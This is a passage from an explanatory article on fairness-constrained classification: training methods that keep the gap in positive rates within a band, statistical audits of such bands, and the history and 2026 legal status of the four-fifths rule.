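Suppose the first model is the loan classifier, with a gap of 0.12, and the band is −0.10 to 0.10. Let η = 2 and B = 1. The gap is 0.02 above the upper bound, so θu rises to 0.04. It is 0.22 above the lower bound, so θl falls to −0.44. The multipliers become λu = 0.388 and λl = 0.240, and their difference is t = 0.148.

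Accepting someone from group 1 now carries an extra cost of t/p1 = 0.148/0.5, or about 0.30 of a mistake, and accepting someone from group 0 earns a discount of the same size. For a creditworthy applicant in group 1, a refusal costs 1 and an acceptance costs 0.30, so getting this person right is worth only 0.70. The weights for the second round are:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy | 0.70 | 1.30 |
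| Not creditworthy | 1.30 | 0.70 |

The second model will accept fewer people from group 1 and more from group 0. If it overshoots to a gap of −0.05, the next update lowers t to 0.080, and the extra cost falls to 0.16. The method continues until further rounds would improve the result by less than a chosen amount.

The output is a collection of models, and the lender uses one chosen at random for each applicant. The mixture can reach a gap that no single model has, much as a lottery does among tied scores. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture's error rate is close to the lowest possible for that type of model within the constraints, and that its gap exceeds the bounds only slightly. The proof assumes that each round finds the best model for its weights, which practical algorithms only approximate. With two groups, it could take 2.6 billion rounds to guarantee a gap at most about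 0.01 outside the bounds on the training data, with at most about two points of extra error.

In practice the method needs far fewer, but it still takes a lot of computing resources. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, a guide to the method, warns that retraining can be slow and that two identical applicants may get different answers. *FIFA* (2022), which combines the method with a technique for unbalanced data, adds that storing every model is impractical for large neural networks.

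Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler version that produces one model. With two groups, the extra cost in group 1 determines the discount in group 0, so the lender can try a range of values for the extra cost, train a model for each, and keep the best. On test data, that model did almost as well as the mixture. With four groups there are three values to vary, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

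On four datasets, the mixture generally matched or beat three older methods at the same gap. One of these methods was threshold adjustment under strict equality. Cruz and Hardt later criticised this kind of comparison as unfair to threshold adjustment.

In *OmniFair*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021) also search for a single cost, but faster. They prove that the gap moves in only one direction as the cost rises, so they don't need to try a whole grid of values. Their system was up to 270 times as fast as methods that constrain the training itself. If a training algorithm doesn't accept weights, the lender can copy records instead. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, become two copies of one record and three of another. The system enforces the tolerance on the lender's own data, and Zhang, Chu and colleagues warn that the model may violate it on new people.

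### A price on the gap

Many methods add a penalty to the loss instead of a constraint. The lender chooses a price ρ and trains the model to minimise

loss + ρ × |g|

usually with a smooth stand-in for g. This is easy to program, but the lender sets the price of a gap without knowing what gap will result.

In the earlier example with uniform scores, ρ takes the place of the threshold shift t, and setting ρ to 0.06 gives a gap of 0.10. Suppose that in another pair of equal-sized groups, one group's scores are uniform between 0.4 and 1 and the other's are uniform between 0 and 0.6. The same ρ then gives a gap of 0.47, and the lender would have to raise ρ to 0.17 to reduce the gap to 0.10. A method with a constraint makes this adjustment automatically.

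Sometimes no penalty weight ρ produces the gap the lender wants. In the example with two neighbourhoods, each additional percentage point of gap lowers the error rate by a third of a point. If ρ is below 1/3, the best choice is the largest useful gap, 0.60, and if ρ is above 1/3, it is zero. A lender that wants a gap of 0.10 will therefore miss it however slowly it raises ρ, because the gap drops from 0.60 to zero as ρ passes 1/3. With a constraint on the gap instead, the lender would accept a mixture of the two extremes.

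One remedy is to penalize only the part of the gap outside the band. A large enough penalty weight keeps the best model at the bound without pushing it further in. In the uniform example, any weight above 0.06 on the excess over 0.10 gives a gap of exactly 0.10. The lender still has to guess a large enough weight, and a very large one can make training unstable.

Lohaus and colleagues search for the penalty weight instead. They apply it to a convex stand-in for the signed gap, not its absolute value, so a large weight can push the gap below zero. They prove that the real gap changes continuously with the weight if the loss has a suitable shape and almost nobody has a margin of exactly zero. The neighbourhood example breaks the second condition, because everyone in a neighbourhood has the same margin. If the gap changes continuously and is positive at a weight of 0 and negative at a weight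 of 1, some weight in between must give a gap of zero. The method finds that weight by bisection, and could just as easily stop where the gap equals u.

This method reached gaps close to zero on all six datasets, which only one of the other trained methods matched. The proof covers the gap but not accuracy, and on the Adult dataset the models with the smallest gaps predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone.

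### Training with privacy protection

A trained model can leak information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this leakage by guaranteeing that adding or removing any one person's record has little effect on the probability that training produces any particular model. The usual method limits each person's contribution to a training step and adds random noise to the sum of the contributions.

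A band makes this harder because one person's effect on the gap depends on everyone else. An acceptance in group 1 raises the gap by 1/n1, and in a small random batch of records, n1 depends on who is in the batch. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* with a small table of noisy counts. At each step, they add up the model's smoothed acceptances and refusals in each group and add noise to each total. These totals give the group sizes and the gap, so the method can update the weights and the multipliers without measuring the gap from the records again.

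The noise matters most for small groups. If it typically shifts each total by 1.4 people, the estimated rate is off by about 0.01 in a group of 100 and by about 0.1 in a group of 10. Privacy is another reason to use a band, because exact equality is generally impossible under differential privacy. Yaghini and colleagues note this and therefore use only constraints that allow some slack.

With a strong privacy setting, their image classifier, trained on photographs of celebrities, was 90 per cent accurate with a gap of 0.10, compared with 95 per cent accuracy without privacy. Simpler models trained on Adult and two other tabular datasets were sometimes nearly as accurate as they were without privacy. They also enforced constraints on 18 groups at once. On Adult, the real gaps stayed within the limits they had set, even though training used smoothed decisions.

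The main weakness is that the cap on each person's influence, which protects privacy, can also stop the model from reaching the band. When Yaghini and colleagues removed the noise and required a false negative rate of zero, training never satisfied the constraint if the cap was below a certain level. Looser constraints worked with smaller caps, so a lender that wants strong privacy and a narrow band may have to give up some of one to get the other.

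### Exact search over small trees

If the models are simple enough, a computer can also search for the best one without gradients. A decision tree sorts applicants using a few yes-or-no questions and gives everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf, the same decision. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2023) presents a method that finds the most accurate tree of a given depth that satisfies the band on the training data. The method counts actual decisions, so it avoids the errors a stand-in for them could introduce.

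Their method builds large trees from the best small ones. For each possible first question, it splits the records in two and solves each half separately. A limit on the gap seems to prevent this, because a branch that favours group 1 may be fine if another branch favours group 0. The solution is to keep two totals that can only grow. Each leaf that accepts people adds its share of group 1 to the first total and its share of group 0 to the second. Each leaf that refuses people does the reverse. For the whole tree, the totals are

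r1 + (1 − r0) = 1 + g

r0 + (1 − r1) = 1 − g

The loan classifier's totals are 1.12 and 0.88. With a tolerance of 0.10, neither total may exceed 1.10, so the classifier fails. If part of a tree already exceeds a limit, no choice in the remaining branches can bring the total back down, so the search can discard that part. The search keeps every other partial tree unless another beats it on mistakes and on both totals.

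van der Linden and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets with a tolerance of 0.01 and trees of up to three levels. It was several orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose optimisation software, though somewhat slower than a method designed only for this task.

The guarantee is stronger than that of any other training method here, but it covers very few models. The lender has to turn every fact into yes-or-no questions beforehand, and a three-level tree has at most eight leaves. Many people therefore get the same answer, the possible gaps in positive rates are far apart, and a narrow band may allow only inaccurate trees.

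### Choosing the tolerance after training

All of these methods have to retrain the model when the band changes. A lender that adjusts thresholds after training needs only the applicants' scores and groups and a search for the threshold shift t, so it can respond to a new rule at once. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, keep this advantage but train the model so that the later adjustment works better.

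They start by splitting the accuracy at any tolerance into the accuracy under strict parity and the lender's gain from relaxing it. In the uniform example, strict parity puts group 1's threshold at 0.60. Lowering it to 0.56 lets the lender accept people who score between 0.56 and 0.60. Accepting someone who scores 0.59 prevents 0.18 expected mistakes, while accepting someone who scores 0.52 would prevent only 0.04. The gain is therefore larger, and comes at a smaller tolerance, when more people score close to the strict-parity threshold.

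The model transforms each applicant's data and predicts repayment from the result. Training penalises wrong predictions, and also penalises scores between 1/2 and the strict-parity threshold for being far from that threshold. After training, the lender can choose any tolerance and find the matching shift by bisection.

A method could show a large gain from relaxing strict parity just by being less accurate under strict parity, so a large gain isn't valuable in itself. The evidence for Sakata and Fukuchi's method comes from their experiments, which scored each method by the area of good combinations of accuracy and gap that its results covered. A larger area is better. The table compares their method with Zeng and colleagues' method, which uses ordinary threshold adjustment, and with FairBiNN, which trains a new model for each setting.

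| | Ordinary thresholds | Sakata and Fukuchi | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Adult | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The improvement over ordinary thresholds is clear on CelebA, but on Adult it is smaller than the variation between runs. This fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that ordinary thresholds are hard to beat on large tabular datasets. The new method handles only two groups and doesn't yet cover equalised odds. It also uses each applicant's group at the time of the decision, so it doesn't help a lender that isn't allowed to use that information.

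### Setting unequal bounds

A lender with an asymmetric band, such as −0.02 to 0.10, has fewer methods to choose from, because many accept only a single tolerance.

| Method | Unequal l and u |
|---|---|
| Convex and concave stand-ins (Zhang, Wu and Wu) | yes, with a separate limit for each side |
| Reweighting (Agarwal and colleagues) | yes, with a separate slack for each inequality |
| *OmniFair* | no, one tolerance |
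| Penalty on the absolute gap | no bounds at all |
| Private training (Yaghini and colleagues) | yes, if the band includes zero |
| Exact trees (van der Linden and colleagues) | one tolerance as published, but limits of 1 + u and 1 − l would work |
| Sakata and Fukuchi | one tolerance as published, but the search for t would work with any band |

The AIF360 toolkit's single-model version of Agarwal and colleagues' method is more restrictive than the method itself. It takes one number as its limit, and the gap between two groups can be up to twice that number, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on tools for reducing bias. This is probably because the method compares each group's rate with the overall rate. In that case, a lender that wants a tolerance of 0.10 should enter 0.05 if the groups are equal in size. If one group makes up nine-tenths of the applicants,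 the same setting would hold the gap to about 0.056.

If the unconstrained gap is above the upper bound u, a lender whose software accepts only one tolerance can set that tolerance to u, because the lower bound l doesn't affect which classifier is most accurate. After training, the lender only has to check that the gap hasn't fallen below l.

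## Testing whether a gap lies inside the band

An auditor usually has to judge a lender from a sample of its decisions. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 people from each group and finds positive rates of 0.42 and 0.38.

The gap is 0.04. Its standard error, the typical difference between a sample's gap and the true one, is

√(0.42 × 0.58/1,000 + 0.38 × 0.62/1,000) = 0.022

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from −0.003 to 0.083. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95 of every 100 samples.

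### Three questions about one gap

Auditors often confuse three questions: whether the gap is zero, whether there is evidence that it lies outside the band, and whether there is evidence that it lies inside.

The 95 per cent interval includes both zero and 0.08, so the auditor can't rule out equality but hasn't shown it either.

To show that the gap is above the upper bound, the auditor needs an estimate at least 1.645 standard errors above that bound, which keeps the chance of a false accusation at 5 per cent. The observed gap of 0.04 is outside a band of ±0.02, but by less than one standard error, so it is only weak evidence of a violation.

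To show that the gap is inside a band of ±0.10, the auditor runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the gap is 0.10 or more, the other that it is −0.10 or less, and the auditor must reject both at the 5 per cent level. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval, from 0.004 to 0.076, fits inside the band. It fits inside ±0.10 but not ±0.05.

A 90 per cent interval is strict enough for a 5 per cent test because a true gap can be beyond only one of the bounds. A lender outside the band therefore passes only if the test on that side wrongly finds the gap to be within the bound, which happens in at most 5 per cent of samples.

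The answers depend heavily on the size of the sample, even when the rates stay at 0.42 and 0.38:

| People per group | 90% interval | Evidence against zero (95% interval) | Evidence of a gap outside ±0.02 | Evidence of a gap inside ±0.05 | Evidence of a gap inside ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.074 to 0.154 | no | no | no | no |
| 1,000 | 0.004 to 0.076 | no | no | no | yes |
| 20,000 | 0.032 to 0.048 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

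In the bottom row, the gap is clearly not zero and clearly inside ±0.05. This lender would fail a test of equality, while the lender in the top row would pass even though the auditor knows almost nothing about it.

### Compliance as the default

The empirical-likelihood audit of Tang and colleagues starts by giving everyone in the sample the same weight. It then finds the smallest change in the weights that would make the weighted disparity equal a proposed value. A large change is evidence against that value. The test statistic is −2 times the logarithm of the product of the new weights divided by the product of the equal ones. When the proposed value is the true one, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5 per cent of large samples.

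The method needs no formula for the standard error and works well with skewed data. In a simulation of prediction errors with 2,000 observations and two groups, its 95 per cent regions contained the truth 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many resampled datasets. For yes-or-no decisions in large groups, though, the method gives almost the same result as the ordinary standard error.

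To test a band from l to u, Tang and colleagues compare the sample gap with the nearest bound. The statistic is zero if the gap is inside the band. Otherwise it is roughly the distance from the gap to that bound, measured in standard errors and squared. The lender fails if the statistic exceeds 2.71. This cut-off is lower than the usual 3.84 because a lender exactly on a bound gets a statistic of zero in half of all samples, so the 5 per cent of false alarms can all come from the other half.

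Suppose the auditor finds rates of 0.38 for group 1 and 0.44 for group 0, with 1,000 people in each. Under the asymmetric band from −0.02 to 0.10, the gap of −0.06 is 1.8 standard errors below the lower bound, so the statistic is about 3.3 and the lender fails. Under a symmetric band of ±0.10, the statistic would be zero.

In this test, the auditor assumes that a lender complies unless there is enough evidence against it. That is reasonable when a regulator is deciding whether to punish the lender, but passing does not show that the lender complies. The test is also easier to pass when the auditor collects less data. With 100 people per group, as in the loan table, an auditor could flag a violation of the ±0.10 band only if the observed gap were above about 0.21.

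The problem is worst in the paper's procedure for exact parity, which issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data can't rule out a gap of zero. The loan classifier's gap is 0.12, but an auditor who followed this rule would have to certify it, because with so few people the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.02 to 0.26 and so includes zero.

Tang and colleagues compare a group's rate with a reference rate, such as the other group's. They also state that estimating the reference from the sample makes no difference when the sample is large, which is wrong when both rates have similar sampling errors. In the worked example, treating group 0's rate of 0.38 as known would shrink the standard error from 0.022 to 0.016, and the 95 per cent interval would wrongly exclude zero.

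The flaw appears to affect their main result on COMPAS, which concerns predictive parity. They estimate that, among defendants the tool scored as likely to reoffend, the share who did was between 0.018 and 0.058 higher for black defendants than for white defendants. But they report a sample of 2,174 people, and with rates near 0.6, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of that combined size is at least 0.04, twice the published margin of 0.02. With a margin of 0.04, the interval would just include zero. In their October 2026 paper, Tang and colleagues add the missing condition, that the error in the reference rate must be small compared with ordinary sampling error.

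That later paper also distinguishes two uses of an audit. To certify a violation, the auditor flags the lender only if the lower confidence limit for the gap is above the tolerance. In the worked example the limit is 0.004, which is evidence of some gap in the expected direction but not of one above 0.05. For early warnings, the paper offers more sensitive tests, which miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. Both uses start by assuming that the lender complies, so neither can establish that a lender is inside the band.

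An auditor who checks many groups will also flag some by chance. Tang and colleagues handle this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. Their proof assumes that the groups don't overlap, but some of their COMPAS groups do, since they tested young men as well as all men.

### Making the lender prove compliance

Equivalence testing reverses the default by assuming that the gap is at or beyond a bound, and the lender passes only if the data contradict this. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, take the method from drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that two versions of a drug work alike, and failing to detect a difference isn't enough. The pair of one-sided tests in the worked example is an equivalence test.

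The recommended verdicts are pass, fail and insufficient information. The third matters because a lender can miss a pass without having done anything wrong. If a lender's two groups both had a true rate of 0.40, a sample of 1,000 people per group would pass a band of ±0.10 almost every time, but would pass a band of ±0.05 only 48 per cent of the time. With 100 people per group, the lender could not pass even at ±0.10, because the 90 per cent interval for the gap would be wider than the band.

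A lender whose true gap is close to the tolerance needs far more data to pass. If the true rates are 0.42 and 0.38, it takes about 30,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing at ±0.05. Some auditors can query a model only a limited number of times. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) presents a test against a tolerance for this situation, with the evidence reviewed as the answers arrive. An auditor can't simply repeat an ordinary 5 per cent test after each batch, because every repetition adds another chance of a false result.

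Equivalence testing is the better choice when a party claims to comply, since that party usually holds the data and can collect more. Its main drawback is that small lenders, and lenders with few records for some groups, can lack the data to pass however carefully they set their thresholds. A regulator that treated "insufficient information" as a failure would in effect ban those lenders from using a classifier.

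Either kind of test can go wrong if the standard error is wrong. Price audits often use a regression to compare prices between groups after adjusting for risk. Huang and Hooker point out that a pricing algorithm always quotes the same price for the same profile, so the variation left over in the regression isn't the random noise that the usual formula assumes. On quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, correcting the formula changed standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction.

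A gap can differ from zero without being too large, as the insurers also show. Huang and Hooker tested whether rating factors were acting as stand-ins for race. The usual formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, all 34 had a statistically significant effect, but only 16 exceeded the threshold for a substantial one. The data covered postal areas rather than individuals, so the results demonstrate the method but don't support a judgment about any company. The problem with the usual formula doesn't arise for the simple gap in positive rates, because the formula in the worked example measures only sampling variation.

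### Aiming at a narrower band

A lender can also prepare for new data during training. If a bound binds in training, chance puts the model's gap in the population above that bound about half the time, as Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove for large samples. The remedy is a margin:

gap in the training data + z × standard error ≤ u

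For 95 per cent assurance, z is 1.645. With an upper bound of 0.10 and the standard error of 0.022, the lender should aim for a gap of 0.064.

Adding this margin directly usually makes the training problem non-convex and so harder to solve. Xue and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold under every small reweighting of the training records, with z setting the maximum size. In large samples this has the same effect as the margin. If the lender doesn't know which bound will bind, it can train once without a margin to find out, then add a margin only to that bound.

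Tests on the Adult income data used tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05, with each test repeated 100 times. Ordinary constrained training met the tolerance on new data about half the time, while the proposed method met it about as often as promised. Switching from ordinary constrained training to the proposed method, with 95 per cent assurance of meeting the tolerance, increased the error rate by about 2 per cent.

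With a larger sample, the margin can be smaller and so adds less to the error rate. In the example with uniform scores, aiming for 0.064 instead of 0.10 would add about a quarter of a percentage point. With 100,000 people per group, the margin would be less than 0.004 and would add about 0.02 points.

A lender that also has to pass an equivalence test needs a larger margin, because the auditor's sample adds more chance error. If the lender trains on 1,000 people per group and the auditor tests 1,000 others, the lender must aim for a gap of about 0.013 to have a 95 per cent chance of passing at ±0.10. With samples of this size, a fairly wide band combined with a strict test is almost as demanding as strict parity.

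The guarantee from Xue and colleagues is exact only in the limit of large samples. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) gives one that holds for finite samples and any distribution of scores. In its main example, the lender wants the gap in true positive rates to be at most α with probability at least 1 − q. The lender sorts the scores of the creditworthy people in each group and uses those scores as candidate thresholds. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n scores, the share of all creditworthy people in the group who score below it follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, as long as few people share a score. The lender can therefore calculate the chance that each pair of thresholds produces a gap larger than α. It discards pairs for which this chance exceeds q and picks the one with the lowest estimated error from the rest.

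At least one pair survives if each group has at least

ln(q/2) / ln(1 − α)

creditworthy people, rounded up. For α = 0.05 and q = 0.05, this is 72. But that minimum is enough only for thresholds so high that the lender accepts almost nobody, which makes both true positive rates close to zero. Thresholds that accept 80 per cent of creditworthy people would need about 500 per group.

The stated probability also applies to each pair of thresholds separately. The guarantee can be weaker for a pair chosen as the best of many on the same records, so a cautious lender would check its final choice on fresh data. On simulated data with 1,000 records, Li and colleagues found that an existing threshold method substantially exceeded its tolerance, while their own method came much closer to the intended level of fairness.

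### When nobody recorded the group

Many lenders don't record each person's group. They can estimate it from surnames and addresses, but such estimates usually give only a range for the gap.

In the earlier neighbourhood examples, 80 per cent of people in the north and 20 per cent in the south belong to group 1. Suppose the lender accepts 50 per cent of northerners and 38 per cent of southerners. If group makes no difference within a neighbourhood, the positive rates are

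r1 = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.476

r0 = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.404

and the gap is 0.072. If instead neighbourhood makes no difference within a group, the gap has to be 0.12/0.6 = 0.20 to produce the observed difference between north and south. With no assumption about who is accepted in each neighbourhood, any gap from −0.28 to 0.52 fits the data. A larger sample doesn't narrow this range, because the missing information is about groups, not about rates.

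Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the results of the two simple calculations if two conditions hold. The first is that, on average, people in group 1 are accepted more often than others with the same estimated probability of belonging to it. The second is that, within each group, people with a higher estimated probability are accepted more often. (If both relationships are reversed, the upper and lower bounds swap.) An auditor can check these conditions on a small set of people whose group is known. If the conditions hold in the example, the gap is between 0.072 and 0.20, so the auditor still can't say whether it is inside ±0.10.

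Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on predictions of voter turnout in six American states, using 150,000 people per state and the recorded race of only 1,500 of them. Their bounds contained the true gap every time, allowing for sampling error, and were on average 3.8 times narrower than an earlier method's bounds, which ran from −0.5 to 0.5. It might be fairer to compare them with an estimate from the 1,500 people alone. If those people were a random sample, split equally between the groups, they would give a direct estimate with a margin of error of about 0.05, without requiring the two conditions. But the larger dataset clearly helped in training. The new method met its target on test data in all 12 settings, while a model trained only on the 1,500 met it in none.

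Even a very accurate guess about group membership can leave a wide range for error rates. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate the worst case from the error rates of the model that guesses the group. Suppose that in the loan table the lender guesses each applicant's group, and wrongly places 1 per cent of all applicants in each one. If the guessed groups have equal true positive rates and contain 25 and 15 per cent of all applicants as creditworthy members, the true gap could still be as large as

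0.01 × (1/0.25 + 1/0.15) = 0.107

So a lender that guesses people's groups correctly 98 per cent of the time can't guarantee a gap within ±0.10. In the worst case, which is unlikely but possible, all the wrong guesses concern creditworthy people and widen the gap. Bharti and colleagues also show that equalising rates across the guessed groups minimises the worst-case gap only if mistakes are equally common in both directions. Otherwise, the lender should leave a small, calculated difference between the rates.

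### When only accepted people have outcomes

Equal opportunity raises another problem, because a lender learns who repays only among the people it accepts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that a gap calculated from these people alone is always zero. They were all accepted, so the true positive rate is 1 in both groups.

In the loan table, the lender would know that 40 people repaid in group 1 and 24 in group 0, but not how many of the 50 and 62 people it refused would have repaid. If all the refused people in a group were creditworthy, the group's true positive rate would be 40/90 = 0.44 for group 1 or 24/86 = 0.28 for group 0. If none were, the rate would be 1 for either group. The gap could therefore be anything from −0.56 to 0.72.

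A lender can predict the missing outcomes, but errors in the predictions distort the estimated gap. If it correctly predicts that 10 of the refused people in group 1 would repay, but predicts 12 in group 0 when the truth is 6, the estimated rates are 40/50 = 0.80 and 24/36 = 0.67. The estimated gap is 0.13, although the true rate is 0.80 in both groups.

Valdrighi and colleagues divide the tolerance between the gap calculated with predicted outcomes and the distortion that prediction errors can cause. For example, the true gap in accuracy between groups stays within 0.10 if the calculated gap and the possible distortion are each at most 0.05. Equal opportunity requires stricter limits on both. The distortion is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people or predicts their outcomes better.

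To judge those predictions, the lender needs outcomes for people like the ones it refuses, so it sometimes has to accept applicants it would otherwise turn down. Valdrighi and colleagues built this into a training method and tested it in a simulated loan market with a tolerance of 0.05. Their method had an average gap of 0.03 in true positive rates, while three methods that measured fairness only among accepted people had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. The lender's money grew from 1,000 units to 1,246 under their method and to about 1,630 under the other three, so its profit was less than half as large.

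## Who sets the bounds, and on what grounds

Every method described so far takes l and u as given. There is no mathematical reason to prefer a tolerance of 0.05 to 0.10, so somebody has to choose. People most often borrow the figure from the four-fifths rule in American employment law.

### The four-fifths rule as a screen

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. The agencies generally see evidence of "adverse impact" when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer then has to show that its test or procedure is related to the job, which the agencies don't require when there is no adverse impact.

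Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, reprint an example that the agencies published in 1979. The last column adds the differences:

| Group | Hiring rate | Ratio to highest rate | Gap from highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | | |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Only the American Indian rate is below four-fifths. A band of ±0.10 would have flagged the Hispanic rate as well.

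The guidelines leave room for judgement on both sides of the threshold. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people, or if a recruitment drive has changed who applies. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can consider results from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere.

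The agencies wrote in 1979 that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. They needed a way to focus because the EEOC was facing up to 80,000 investigations a year. Watkins and Chen trace the 80 per cent figure to California in 1972 and found no official reason for it. According to an anecdotal account, it was a compromise between one camp that wanted 70 per cent and another that wanted 90. The drafters would have liked a statistical test, but the state's consultants had no practical way to run one.

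None of the official texts that Watkins and Chen reprint explains why the rule limits the ratio of hiring rates rather than the difference between them. It was probably because one figure had to serve for every kind of job. A fixed band on the difference is nearly useless when an employer rejects almost everyone, whereas a ratio adjusts to the hiring rate and is easy to calculate.

Raghavan and Kim criticise that adjustment in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. They compare an employer that hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 per cent. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the difference is 5 jobs at the first employer and 170 at the second. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first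 is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

### From a screen to a training target

In 2015 a group of computer scientists turned the rule into a metric called "disparate impact", although they said they chose 0.8 for notational convenience. Unlike the rule, which divides by the highest rate, the metric divides by the majority group's rate, so it never flags a majority group that does worse. It also counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as a failure, which would reverse the agencies' verdict on the Hispanic applicants above, and it has none of the rule's exceptions.

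Software then spread the 80 per cent threshold. In February 2022, six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and Chen examined suggested it, and one of them, Aequitas, also applied it to false positive rates. Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then taken 80 per cent from AIF360. A toolkit's developers can therefore set the bounds for people who have never thought about what the bounds should be.

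The four-fifths figure has little legal weight in this role. American courts mostly rely on statistical significance tests, and in 2021 a federal court decided that an employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule and still face a claim. The rule is even less relevant to lenders, since federal fair lending regulations don't mention it.

Raghavan and Kim are mainly concerned about developers using the ratio as a target when they choose which model to build, whereas investigators use it to review past decisions about real applicants. Some developers remove inputs that contribute to a disparity, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes, without finding out why the disparity arose. A firm can also add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data, which raises that group's measured rate but changes nothing for real applicants. Even without such manipulation, a model that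 passes on applicants in New York may fail on applicants in Atlanta.

They also point out that a model that selects people at random passes any test of equal selection rates. This is a good objection to an audit that checks only selection rates, but a weak objection to training within a band, because a developer who also maximises accuracy would not choose such a model.

Watkins and Chen cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The earlier example with uniform scores shows how this could happen. Without a constraint, the positive rates are 0.625 and 0.375, a ratio of 0.60. The most accurate classifier that satisfies the four-fifths rule has rates of 0.564 and 0.451, a ratio of exactly 0.80. If every employer trained its model this way, their ratios would cluster around the cut-off, and an agency could no longer use the cut-off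 to decide whom to investigate. Watkins and Chen also fear that firms will treat a pass as proof of compliance and skip the more demanding work of reducing discrimination. They acknowledge that they have no data yet on how the toolkits affect the people being judged.

There is still a case for a simple number, because anyone can check it and it is harder for a firm to argue around than a standard that depends on context. Despite their criticism, Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates in audits. These comparisons don't need true labels, so past discrimination in the labels can't distort them, and they give firms a reason to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps. Raghavan and Kim would also have firms check a model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether the same score means the same outcome in each group before using it.

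Most of these criticisms apply to using 0.8 as a pass mark. If a ratio below 0.8 only starts an inquiry, a false alarm wastes some time, and other evidence is still available when the ratio misses a problem. The exact figure matters a great deal when a ratio above 0.8 ends the inquiry, and nobody has given a good reason for choosing 0.8.

### American law at the end of 2026

The guidelines implement Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Under its disparate-impact provisions, an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then respond that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses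 to adopt an alternative that causes less disparity.

The federal government now opposes this form of liability. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion the Justice Department sent to the EEOC on 9 June, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It would limit liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination. The opinion doesn't mention the four-fifths figure, but its reasoning would apply equally to a threshold of 70 or 90 per cent. It is the executive branch's view of the law, not a court ruling, and it describes the guidelines as still in effect.

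Other changes followed quickly:

- On 29 June the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).
- On 31 July a rule took effect that removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* expects a limited effect on private employers.
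- By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC planned to complete the rescission in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule is still formally in place in December 2026. The plan covers the interpretive parts of the guidelines, which probably include the rule, and leaves other agencies free to keep applying them. In a letter to the EEOC's chair, Representative Scott complains that the commission has decided to stop enforcing the ban on disparate impact altogether.

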